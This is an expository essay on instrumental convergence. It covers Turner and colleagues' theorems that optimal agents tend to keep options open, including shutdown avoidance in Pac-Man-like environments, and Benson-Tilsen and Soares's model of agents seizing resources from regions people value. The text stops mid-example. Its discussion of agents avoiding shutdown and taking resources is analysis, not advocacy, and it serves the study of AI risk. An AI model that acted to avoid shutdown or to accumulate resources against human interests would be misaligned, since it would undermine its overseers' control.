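# When keeping options open diverges from optimal play, and what that means for predictions of power-seeking

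## What it means to keep options open and to play optimally

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as survival, resources and power. For example, a machine for making paperclips and a machine for calculating digits of pi both do better if they stay switched on and have plenty of energy. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) start from this thesis because it seems to let people predict that a system will seek power even if they don't know its goals. In its most general form, the prediction is that a capable agent will keep its options open, or preserve its optionality. An agent's optionality is how many different futures it can still bring about from its current position.

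We can test the forecast wherever someone can work out the best action exactly. Mathematicians can do this for idealised agents and for some problems about when to give up an option, and computers have done it for certain board games. Programmers have also built simulated agents whose only reward is having options. In some of these cases the best action keeps options open, and in others it gives them up.

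### Where the prediction comes from

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless designers counteract them. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of Omohundro's March 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess once it is unplugged, so being unplugged is very bad by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. It will also acquire space, time, energy and matter, because having more of these helps with almost any goal, including chess.

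Nick Bostrom (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will*. An instrumental value is convergent if attaining it would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, and his candidates are self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because people have no drive to file tax returns, even though filing them serves most of the things they want. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that power itself plays little explicit part in either paper, but that most of the items on such lists are forms of it, because an agent must survive to affect anything, and money or knowledge lets it affect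 more.

### Optimal play

To compare the best action with the action that keeps options open, we need an exact definition of "best." The usual framework is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice over time with four parts: states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, and a reward function, which assigns each state a number and represents the agent's goal. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state.

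Rewards arrive step by step, and the discount rate γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its undiscounted value; with γ at 0.99, it counts for about 90%. An agent with γ near 1 is far-sighted, and one with γ at 0 considers only the next state. An optimal policy achieves the highest possible expected total of discounted reward for a given reward function. A different reward function may have a quite different optimal policy in the same world.

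A board game, or part of one, is solved when somebody has computed the result under perfect play, and strongly solved when the computation covers every position. In noughts and crosses, for example, two perfect players always draw, and a computer can list the result of every position in moments. Computers have also done this for every chess position with few enough pieces on the board. Each player's goal in a solved game is always to win or, failing that, to draw.

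### One state against three

The running example is a small fork. If an agent goes left from the starting point, it reaches a final state, A, and stays there forever. If it goes right, it reaches an anteroom, from which it must move to one of three final states, B, C or D, and stay there. Each state has a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows all the rewards before it moves.

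Suppose first that the agent is so far-sighted that only its final state matters. It then goes right exactly when B, C or D has a higher reward than A. Each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of them are on the right, so going right is optimal with probability 3/4. Integration also gives 3/4. If A's reward is x, all three states on the right have lower rewards with probability x³, so going right is optimal with probability 1 − x³, which averages 3/4 as x runs from 0 to 1.

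The symmetry argument works for any continuous distribution, including the uniform one. With a thousand final states on the right, the probability that going right is optimal would be 1000/1001. The argument does require that the rewards be drawn independently from one common distribution and that going right carry no penalty. Later sections relax both conditions by making the rewards depend on each other and by penalizing the agent for going right.

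Impatience weakens the pull of the larger side. For a general γ, the agent compares A's reward with a blend of two quantities: the anteroom's reward, with weight 1 − γ, and the best reward beyond it, with weight γ. The average of the anteroom's reward is 1/2 and the average of the best of three is 3/4. Since a uniform draw falls below any number between 0 and 1 with a probability equal to that number, the chance that right is optimal comes to

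(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

A completely short-sighted agent (γ = 0) is therefore as likely to go left as right, however many states lie behind the anteroom. At γ = 0.9, the probability of going toward the anteroom is 72.5%.

The 3/4 describes an observer's uncertainty about which rewards the agent has, not how often a given agent goes right. A far-sighted agent whose rewards are 0.9 for A and 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 for the others goes left every time, because A is its best ending, even though right offers three times as many endings. Across all the draws in which A has the highest reward, A's reward averages 0.8 and the best reward on the right averages 0.6, so an agent that went right merely to have more choice would give up 0.2 on average.

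### Three ways to measure options

Mobility, the oldest and crudest measure here, comes from board games. It is the number of legal moves a player has, often compared with the opponent's. In the starting position of chess, each side has 20. If White advanced the king's pawn two squares and could then move again, White would have 30 moves to choose from. Advancing the leftmost pawn two squares instead would give 21. Counting moves is quick, but it ignores where they lead, so three moves into the same dead end count as three options. In noughts and crosses, mobility can't distinguish good moves from bad, because every move that doesn't end the game leaves the same number of empty squares.

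Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, introduced a more careful measure in 2005. Empowerment is the most information that an agent's next n actions can carry about the state that follows. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey with the same main title, motivate it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, without having any particular bottle in mind. For an agent in state s the formula is

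empowerment(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s),

where A is the sequence of the next n actions, S′ is the state that results, and p(a) is a probability distribution over action sequences. The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It equals H(S′) − H(S′ | A). H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, so this is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the actions, less the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The maximum is taken over all ways of choosing actions, because empowerment concerns what the agent could do and not what it will do.

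In a deterministic world each action sequence has exactly one outcome, so H(S′ | A) is zero and only H(S′) is left to maximise. H(S′) is greatest when the agent chooses its actions so that all k reachable states are equally likely, which gives an empowerment of log₂ k bits. Salge and colleagues illustrate this with a grid on which an agent can step in four directions or stand still. Five steps allow 3,125 action sequences, but in the middle of a large open floor these lead to only 61 different squares, so the agent's empowerment is about 5.9 bits. In a corner it can reach 21 squares, and its empowerment is about 4.4 bits.

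Having control is different from using it. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a hiker on a mountain, who can be empowered either by climbing to the peak, where every trail is open, and staying there, or by walking down a trail of their choice. Staying at the peak maximises potential empowerment, the paper's term for empowerment as Klyubin and colleagues defined it, so an agent that seeks only this has no reason to walk down.

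Neither mobility nor empowerment refers to goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, built goals into a third measure, which they write in capitals as POWER. It is the average, over many possible reward functions, of how well an optimal agent could do from a state:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of ( V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ).

Here R is a reward function drawn from some chosen distribution, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward that any policy can earn under R when starting from s. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward of the current state, which the agent cannot control. A reward of 1 at every future step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ nears 1, and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ rescales that total to 1. POWER is thus an average reward per step for an agent that acts optimally for whichever R is drawn.

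The table below shows the value of each measure in the fork. The last row is for a broken version of the anteroom, in which the agent still has three moves but, whichever it picks, a random device sends it to B, C or D with equal chances.

| State | Mobility | One-step empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the left-hand final state | 1 (stay) | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Anteroom on the right | 3 | 1.58 bits | 3/4 |
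| Anteroom with the random device | 3 | 0 bits | 1/2 |

All three measures rank the working anteroom above A. Once the device is in place, mobility is still 3, while the other two fall to the level of a state with no choice. Mobility, as studied in games, and POWER, as studied in MDPs, can therefore differ, so applying a result about one to the other requires an argument.

Empowerment also diverges from goal-based measures. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can have any amount of empowerment over a distractor, something it can set freely but that has no bearing on its task. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compared empowerment with a score for how reliably a person could attain each goal on a list, and with how much the person's behaviour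 reveals about the goal. In randomly generated one-step environments the scores were correlated, but they ranked the same state best only about half the time. Ji and colleagues, however, found that in worlds with finitely many states, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to an unknown reward, provided the distribution of rewards favours no direction over another. The guarantee fails when the distribution is lopsided or the states are continuous.

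Averaging over goals does not solve the distractor problem by itself. Suppose A contains a lamp with a thousand settings, and each setting counts as a separate final state with its own random reward. A's POWER then rises from 1/2 to almost 1, though most people would say the lamp gives the agent little power. POWER always depends on which reward functions are included in the average. Turner and colleagues note that if the distribution rewards only a dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER.

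POWER also assumes an agent that can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy the reader picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say the reader has the power to win the lottery. They describe an environment with five final states, two of which the agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random gets an average reward of 1/2. An agent that knows how to reach the three easy states averages 3/4, and one that can reach all five averages 5/6. For the agent with partial knowledge, the branch with more states is the worse one to enter. Their adjusted version of POWER replaces the optimal policy with the policies the agent actually has, which changes what counts as seeking power.

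### Three claims that need different evidence

Writers on power-seeking often treat three claims as one: that gaining an option without giving anything up never leaves an agent worse off, that the action that leaves more options is better for most possible goals, and that actual agents will take that action.

Free options never lower the best value an agent can reach, because the agent can still pick whatever it would have picked from a smaller set of options. Tarsney proves a version of this simple result for decision trees and applies it to survival and information. With some idealisation, an agent that survives could do nothing and get whatever it would have got by dying, and an agent that learns something for free can ignore it. Tarsney quotes the philosopher Gallow's complaint that a thesis this easy to establish is uninteresting, and replies that it implies an agent may give something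 up or take a risk to get a larger set.

No experiment could overturn the theorem, but evidence can bear on whether its conditions hold, namely that the options are free and that the larger set contains the smaller one. The second condition fails at the fork, where going right opens B, C and D but closes A, so the theorem doesn't determine which way to turn. Tarsney thinks that most, if not all, real choices involve trade-offs of this kind. Other agents complicate matters further. Bostrom notes that an agent whose goals are visible to others may benefit from binding itself to keep its word, in which case it is better off with fewer options.

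The claim that most possible goals favour the action with more options holds for the fork, where three quarters of them do. Proof and exact calculation are the right evidence for such a claim, and Turner and colleagues have proved general versions for MDPs with suitable symmetries. Because there are infinitely many possible goals, any such result needs a way of weighting them. It must also compare the action with its alternatives, since an action that helps with most goals is the best one for most goals only if no alternative helps more. GreaterWrong's *Instrumental convergence*, a reference article, gives the example of a traveller who could get to San Francisco by buying a $20,000 plane ticket. Buying it serves the traveller's goal better than doing nothing, but not as well as buying a ticket from another seller for $400.

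Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from an instrumental value being useful to agents being likely to pursue it. That inference requires the agent's actual goals to resemble a random draw from the pool of goals that was counted, and people who design AI systems do not choose goals at random. In an example from GreaterWrong, an agent cares greatly about one particular oak tree, so it is irrelevant that most other goals would favour cutting the tree down for wood. The inference also requires the agent to be good enough at finding the best action. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards and that learned policies are rarely optimal, and they state that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. Bostrom expected to predict which instrumental values an agent would pursue, but not its specific actions. He also allowed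 that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks cheap technology or arrives after its competitors have taken everything.

To learn what actual agents do, researchers have to observe real systems and know something about the goals that training gives them. Solved games have a fixed goal and a known best move, so researchers can use them to answer a narrower question, namely how often the move that preserves the most options is also the best one. A strong chess program guards its pawns in most positions but gives one up when that leads to checkmate. An observer who thought it valued pawns for their own sake would predict most of its moves correctly but miss the sacrifice. Simulated agents rewarded for empowerment seek options because they are built to, so their behaviour is not evidence that an agent with another goal would do the same. Experiments with them can show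 which other achievements, such as staying alive or balancing a pole, come with having options and which do not.

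## Proofs that most goals favour having more options

The fork was easy to analyse because its four final states differed only in their rewards, and three of them lay on the right. Turner and colleagues extended this symmetry argument to finite MDPs in general, including ones where actions have random effects. They also dropped the assumption that rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. They released an early version of the paper in 2019 and published the final version in 2021 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

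### What counts as an option

A fixed policy's visit distribution gives the expected number of visits to each state, with a visit t steps ahead counted as γᵗ. In the fork with γ at 0.9, going left gives 1 for the starting point and 9 for A. Going right and settling in B gives 1 for the starting point, 0.9 for the anteroom and 8.1 for B. Both sets of numbers add up to 10, because the total is always 1/(1 − γ).

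Multiplying each state's number by its reward and adding the results gives the value of the policy. Choosing a policy therefore amounts to choosing a visit distribution, and the optimal value from a state s is

V\*(s, γ) = max over f in F(s) of f(γ) · r,

where F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from s and r is the list of rewards. The environment alone determines F(s), and the goal enters only through r, so it is possible to compare the options at two states before knowing what the agent wants. Two actions with the same effect lead to the same visit distributions and count only once.

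Visit distributions differ from empowerment partly because they describe an agent's whole route and not just its final state. Turner and colleagues draw two environments in which an agent passes through one of several black states and later reaches one of several red ones. Empowerment is the same in both, however many steps ahead it is measured. But only one environment lets the agent choose its black and red states independently and so always collect the best reward of each colour.

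The paper's main example is a junction with three exits. Going up leads to a dead end, which the agent can never leave. A corridor on the left leads to a pair of states, L1 and L2, and a corridor on the right leads to another pair, R1 and R2. The agent can stay in L1, R1 or R2 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to go straight back to L1.

From R1 the agent can stay, move to R2 for good, or alternate between the two. A visit distribution is non-dominated if it is strictly better than every alternative for some reward function and some discount rate. Alternating between R1 and R2 gives a dominated distribution, because the agent does at least as well by settling in whichever state has the higher reward. Ignoring it therefore never changes the optimal value. Alternating between L1 and L2 gives a non-dominated distribution, because it is the only way to keep returning to L2.

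With independent uniform rewards, the POWER of each state follows from a short calculation. In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, and that reward averages 1/2. From R1 it can have the better of two rewards at every future step, and the better of two uniform draws averages 2/3. From L1 it can have the better of two rewards at the first, third and fifth steps, but at the second, fourth and sixth it is in L1 whatever it does, and L1's reward averages 1/2. Discounting and rescaling gives

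POWER(L1, γ) = (1 − γ)(2/3 + γ/2 + γ² × 2/3 + γ³/2 + …) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A very short-sighted agent has as much POWER at L1 as at R1, because only the next step matters to it and both states offer two options. A far-sighted agent has less POWER at L1 than at R1, because it can spend at most half its time in L2.

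### Counting within an orbit

Another distribution of rewards could reverse this ranking. To get a result that doesn't depend on the distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function only with its own orbit, the set of reward functions that result from swapping which states get which rewards. If the final states in the fork have rewards of 0.9, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, there are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states. A gets the 0.9 in six of them, and in the other 18 a far-sighted agent goes right. The fraction is again 3/4, but it now comes from rearranging one reward function instead of drawing rewards at random.

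In the paper, an inequality holds "for most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many members satisfy it strictly as satisfy its strict reverse. The paper compares this to a vote. Ties don't count and an even split is enough, so "most" is weaker here than in everyday use. For instance, a reward function that gives every state the same reward is the only member of its orbit, and all options are equally good under it. The theorems therefore have a second clause, which says when the reverse inequality does not hold for most reward functions. In that case, more members strictly satisfy the original inequality than its reverse in at least one orbit, but not necessarily in all. The same definitions apply to orbits of probability distributions over reward functions, of which a single known reward function is a special case.

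Turner and colleagues judge whether one set of options is larger than another by checking whether it contains a copy of the other. Counting options would not distinguish L1 from R1, which each have two non-dominated options even though R1 has more POWER. One set contains a copy of another if some exchange of states turns every visit distribution in the second set into one in the first. The exchange must swap states in pairs or leave them alone, so that doing it twice restores the original. Swapping L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 turns "stay in L1" into "stay in R1", and alternating on the left into alternating on the right. Both results are available from R1, which also offers settling in R2, an option with no counterpart on the left.

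The proof pairs off reward functions. Suppose that some reward function makes the options at L1 better than those at R1, and apply the same swap to the rewards. Then

best from R1 after the swap ≥ best from L1 before it > best from R1 before it ≥ best from L1 after the swap.

The first step holds because whatever the agent can do from L1 under the old rewards, it can mirror from R1 under the new ones and earn just as much. The middle step is the supposition. The last step holds because whatever the agent can do from L1 under the new rewards, it can mirror from R1 under the old ones and earn just as much. So every reward function that favours L1 has a partner that favours R1. No two share a partner, because undoing the swap recovers the original. Therefore, at least as many members of the orbit favour R1 as favour L1.

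Suppose a far-sighted agent faces rewards of 0.9 in L1, 0.3 in L2, 0.4 in R1 and 0.7 in R2. It can average 0.9 per step on the left by staying in L1, but only 0.7 on the right. If we swap L1's reward with R1's and L2's with R2's, the agent can average 0.9 on the right, but at most 0.55 on the left, by alternating between L1 and L2. Across all 24 ways of assigning these four rewards, the right is better in 16 and the left in eight. The swap turns each of the eight assignments that favour the left into one that favours the right. The right is better in eight more assignments because the swap turns these into one another.

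### The theorems and their conditions

Proposition 6.6 applies this argument to POWER. If the options at one state contain a copy of the non-dominated options at another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward functions, at every discount rate. Such comparisons cover only two states at a time. Most reward functions rank L1 at least as high as the dead end, and most rank R1 at least as high as L1, but these may be different majorities, so it doesn't follow that most reward functions satisfy both rankings.

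Proposition 6.9 compares actions and comes closest to the ordinary idea of keeping options open. Suppose the options that remain after action a contain a copy of those that remain after action a′. If the agent cannot return to its present state after a′, then a leads to at least as much POWER for most reward functions. If the agent can reach the states beyond a and a′ only by taking one of these actions (or an equivalent) in its present state, then a is also optimal at least as often as a′. Both results hold at every discount rate. At the junction, the right-hand side contains a copy of the left-hand side, corridor included, so going right tends to beat going left. Turner and colleagues also mention a robot crossing a room that contains a vase. The robot tends not to smash the vase straight away because doing so strictly reduces its options.

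The copy has to match exactly, including the timing, and in the fork it doesn't. The agent reaches A in one step but needs two to reach B, C or D, so no exchange of states turns the left-hand visit distribution into a right-hand one. Adding an extra state before A would fix this. Even without that state, the direct calculation for uniform rewards showed that right is optimal 72.5% of the time at γ = 0.9, so the proposition's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a tendency to exist. Turner and colleagues call the symmetries it needs hard to satisfy.

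Theorem 6.13 avoids the timing problem because it covers only agents that maximise average reward over an unlimited future, the limit as γ approaches 1. The time such an agent takes to get somewhere doesn't affect its average reward, so only the share of time a policy eventually spends in each state matters. Turner and colleagues call this list of shares a recurrent state distribution. The fork has four, each with all the time spent in one final state. Under the theorem, if a larger set of these distributions contains a copy of a smaller set, then for most reward functions it is optimal to end up in the larger set at least as often as in the smaller.

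A further condition is that no state in either set appears in any of the agent's other non-dominated long-run alternatives. Otherwise, swapping the rewards could make a third alternative better, and the partner of a reward function that favours the smaller set might favour that alternative instead of the larger set. The fork meets this condition because A on one side and B, C and D on the other are the only alternatives.

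When neither option's outcomes contain a copy of the other's, different goals can favour different options. Suppose going left leads to a state where the agent can stay, and going right leads to two states that it must alternate between forever. If one of the three states has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, going right is better in two of the three possible arrangements. If two states have a reward of 1 and the third has 0, going left is better in two of the three. There is therefore no single answer to which side most goals favour. Tarsney likewise concludes that one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals.

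Uneven randomness also breaks the match. Suppose that going right in the fork has a 1% chance of leaving the agent stuck in a wrecked state, E. A far-sighted agent that goes right then has a 99% chance of spending its future in B, C or D and a 1% chance of spending it in E, and no exchange of states turns the certainty of A into that mixture. The theorem no longer applies, even though the chance that right is optimal under uniform rewards falls only from 75% to 74.75%. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave "almost similar" sets to later work. They expect many of the environments used in reinforcement learning, the training of agents by reward, to be regular enough for the theorem to apply. For example, a robot that can move freely among three similar rooms has long-run distributions that divide into three matching groups.

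Another result in the paper is that if two states can each reach the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 when γ = 0.99. A far-sighted agent therefore gains almost no POWER from a step it could immediately undo, and large differences arise only where returning is slow, uncertain or impossible.

### From final states to shutdown

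Corollary 6.14 applies Theorem 6.13 to a single state. If an agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay forever, then for any chosen one of them, most reward functions lead an agent that maximises average reward to end up somewhere else. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim, that most reward functions lead the agent to end up in the chosen state, is false. The proof swaps the chosen state with one of the others, so that each reward function that makes the chosen state best is matched with one that doesn't.

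The corollary concerns only where an agent ends up staying. It implies that a robot tends not to idle forever in the exact centre of a room, but the robot may still cross the centre many times. An agent can never leave a terminal state, however, so if it tends not to end up in one, it must tend not to enter it at all. Programmers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, and from this Turner and colleagues conclude that, in many such environments, optimal agents tend to avoid being shut down. This conclusion presupposes that avoiding shutdown is physically possible, so it doesn't apply if an operator can switch the agent off whatever it does.

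They illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but remove the usual score, so that any configuration of the game can carry any reward. In the position they show, going left kills the player at once and leads to a "game over" state, while any other move keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal not to go left, though hardly any of them resemble the real score. The corollary doesn't imply that surviving indefinitely is optimal. Each "game over" state displays the configuration at the moment of death, so some of the outcomes that a longer life keeps available may be other deaths. An agent whose highest reward lies in one of these will stay alive until it can reach that state.

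"At least half" is a weak guarantee when there are thousands of alternatives to one terminal state. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), a follow-up paper, strengthens it. At the junction, an agent can reach four states in which it can stay forever: the dead end, L1, R1 and R2. If a reward function makes the dead end strictly best, swapping the dead end's reward with that of L1, R1 or R2 gives three different reward functions under which the dead end is not best. No other reward function that favours the dead end produces any of the same three. So avoiding the dead end is optimal for at least three quarters of every orbit. This guaranteed share grows with the number of alternatives, and the paper suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

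These results hold in the limit of perfect far-sightedness, as γ approaches 1. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues leave to future work a similar extension of the claim that an action is optimal for most reward functions.

Theorem 6.13 covers where agents tend to end up, but not how they get there. If two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes, as at the fork, knowing where the agent ends up is enough to tell which action it took. Turner and colleagues think such forks are reasonably common where actions are irreversible. Elsewhere, an agent may have several routes to the same outcomes, and the best route may not go through the states with the most POWER. An appendix to the paper describes an environment where seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

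Turner had at first drawn a stronger conclusion, that agents seek out whichever future states have the most power, but the early theorem did not show this. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), credits Rohin Shah, later a co-author of the paper, and the researcher Vanessa Kosoy with finding the mistake. One of the relationships the theorem established was "a bit tautological", since both sides depended on how likely each outcome was to be optimal. Turner kept the claim that most agents stay alive in Pac-Man, but only for the far-sighted limit. The orbit argument in the 2021 paper fills the gap by deriving the tendency from the structure of the environment alone.

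The theorems count every member of an orbit equally, though Turner and colleagues say in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some members as goals than others. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the theorems do not establish the version of instrumental convergence that predictions of catastrophe require.

### An earlier proof about resources

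Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) had already obtained a result about resources in a simpler model. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, they set out to put Omohundro's argument into mathematical form. They say the theorems are not difficult and will look trivial to anyone who already finds that argument obvious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced the paper in November 2015 as a poster for a workshop on AI, ethics and society (*New paper*, 2015).

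Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region and divides its stock of resources among the regions. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. An action may use up, preserve or produce resources. Resources include energy, matter and technologies, since having a technology makes further actions possible. The agent's utility is a sum with one term per region, each depending only on that region's final state. The agent knows exactly what every action will do and carries out the best feasible plan.

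Suppose that the agent is indifferent to one region, meaning that its utility is the same whatever happens there. It may still act there to gain resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that preserves whatever resources it uses and at some point produces new ones. A "free lunch" is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to begin with. Their example of a cheap lunch is building solar panels, which uses energy at first and later replaces it. The formal definition is stricter and requires every step to preserve the resources it uses, so a panel that takes a year to generate the energy used to build it would not qualify.

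Theorem 1 states that at least one optimal plan takes new resources from the indifferent region if a cheap lunch is available there and needs only resources that some optimal plan leaves idle. This shows only that taking them does no harm. Theorem 2 has the stronger conclusion that every optimal plan takes resources from the region, provided those resources would support a plan elsewhere that beats the best plan possible without them.

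Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares somewhat about the region. Suppose the agent can achieve a utility of 10 elsewhere without the region's resources and 14 with them. Suppose also that the agent's utility differs by 3 between the best and worst final states of the region. The gain of 4 exceeds the most the agent could lose in the region, so every optimal plan takes resources from the region. If the best and worst states differed by 5, the theorem would not apply.

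Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of m bits. The agent can burn (destroy) a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. It tries to maximise the number of 1s, weighted by region. If one region has weight zero and the others contain at least m zeros at the start, every optimal plan burns all of that region's bits or all but one. If the region instead has a positive weight, every optimal plan leaves at most one 0 there, with every other bit either a 1 or burned. In both cases, people who lived in that region and cared about its original pattern would lose it.

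The two approaches support different claims. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take one utility function that meets their conditions and prove a result about every plan that is optimal for it, without counting goals. This works because extra resources in their model only add possible actions. The orbit argument also covers trade-offs like the one at the fork, but its conclusion holds only for a majority of rearranged goals.

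Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer the physicist Frank Tipler, who had argued that resources are so abundant that powerful machines would leave people alone. In the model, the agent takes a region's resources even when there are plenty elsewhere, unless taking them would use up more resources than it gained or the agent cares enough about the region. They consider the first exception unlikely for the Earth, where a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, about 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in living matter. They also conclude that a powerful agent would trade with people only as long as trade yielded more than force.

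These answers depend heavily on what the model leaves out. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list two omissions. The agent is a perfect planner, so the theorems don't show when a limited one would find the same strategies. The agent also stands outside its environment, which makes self-preservation awkward to represent, and other agents appear only as parts of regions whose behaviour it can predict. Because utility depends only on the final state, delay alone doesn't reduce it, and the agent can collect even small gains before it finishes. An agent that discounts the future or has a deadline might not benefit from visiting a poor region.

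## Cases in which more power is not the likelier choice

A single step of delay can make the option with more power the less likely choice, even for an agent that cares about the future almost as much as the present. In an appendix, Turner and colleagues give an example to show that it is not true by definition that optimal policies seek POWER. An agent can go north or north-east. With rewards drawn from a uniform distribution and γ close to 1, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. Yet going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

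The following layout reproduces these numbers. North leads to a state X and north-east to a state Y. A one-way path runs from X to Y and on to a third state, Z, and the agent can stay in any of the three indefinitely. At X it can still choose among three places to settle, which gives a POWER of 3/4, and at Y between two, which gives 2/3. But going north is better only if X has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent will settle in Y or Z, and passing through X makes it arrive a step later.

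Suppose γ is 0.99 and the three states have rewards of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3 in some order. If X has reward 0.9, an agent that goes north collects a discounted total of 90, against about 50 for one that goes north-east. If X has reward 0.5, going north yields about 0.4 less than going north-east, and if X has reward 0.3, it yields about 0.6 less. Each case covers two of the six possible arrangements. Across all six, going north yields 13 more on average, but the median difference is −0.4.

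POWER is an average, so the two arrangements in which going north gains 40 outweigh the four in which it loses less than 1. The chance that an action is optimal depends on how many reward functions favour it, regardless of how much is at stake in each. An action is therefore more likely to be optimal when the median difference in value is in its favour, and the median can have the opposite sign from the mean.

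The detour doesn't lower the average reward of an agent that maximises that average over an unlimited future, so the example doesn't contradict Theorem 6.13. An agent with any γ below 1 has a reason to take the direct route.

Turner's blog post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* uses travel as an example. Someone who has to reach a randomly chosen point on Earth quickly will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, since most points are too far to reach by car. But if they have a private jet that can fly anywhere from where they are, driving to the airport is a detour. Whether most goals favour going to a place with many onward connections therefore depends on the agent's other options.

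Staying in such a place is even less likely to be optimal. Suppose a hub has exits to six final states, and the agent can also remain there as long as it likes. Remaining preserves all seven possibilities and gives the agent a POWER of 7/8 when γ is near 1, whereas each final state has a POWER of 1/2. But a far-sighted agent remains only if the hub has the highest reward of the seven, which has a probability of 1/7. The blog post compares this to consumers, who earn money in order to spend it. Turner concludes that nobody should expect a theorem that agents always tend to gain or preserve POWER.

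### Patience, skewed rewards and chance

The discount rate γ can determine which of two states has more POWER. Turner and colleagues compare a state that leads straight to a choice of two final states with one where the agent must wait a step before choosing among three. With uniform rewards, the first has a POWER of 2/3 and the second a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4, so the second has more POWER only when γ is above 2/3. In the blog post, two roommates agree that one will pick today's ice cream shop, which gives that roommate short-term POWER, and the other will decide where they live next year, which gives long-term POWER.

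Theorems about the far-sighted limit also leave open how patient an agent has to be for their results to apply. Suppose it can receive a reward of 0.995 per step starting now, or wait one step without reward and then receive 1 per step. Waiting multiplies the value of the second option by γ, so the agent waits only if γ is above 0.995. If the first reward were 0.9999, γ would have to be above 0.9999. For any γ below 1, a more patient agent would choose differently under some reward functions.

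At a moderate discount rate, the shape of the reward distribution can determine which action is more likely to be optimal. Suppose going left leads to a dead end, while going right leads through a corridor of 30 rooms to a choice between two final states. With γ at 0.9, the final choice accounts for only about 4% of the total discounted weight, but it still gives the first room slightly more POWER than the dead end. If rewards are uniformly distributed, going right is optimal 50.7% of the time. If each state's reward is instead the larger of two uniform draws, the first room still has more POWER, but going left is optimal about 54.5% of the time.

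This happens because the new distribution is skewed, with a median of 0.71 and a mean of 0.67. The value of walking the corridor averages many rewards, so it is usually close to the mean. The dead end repeats one reward forever, and a single draw is above the mean five times in nine. A similar reversal in the blog post comes from rewards with negative skew. In an early version of their paper, Turner and colleagues prove that no test based only on the layout of the environment can settle every such comparison, even when all rewards are drawn independently from one distribution. A patient enough agent would go right in two thirds of cases in this example, because only the three final states would matter to it.

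Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular chance events can break the symmetry that Theorem 6.13 needs. The 1% risk in the fork barely changed the odds under uniform rewards, but the theorem guarantees a majority in every orbit, and a risk of that size can make this guarantee fail. Suppose going right leads to one wrecked state, E, with probability 0.5%, to another, F, with the same probability, and otherwise to the agent's choice of B, C or D. Suppose also that one state has a reward of 0 and every other state has a reward of 1.

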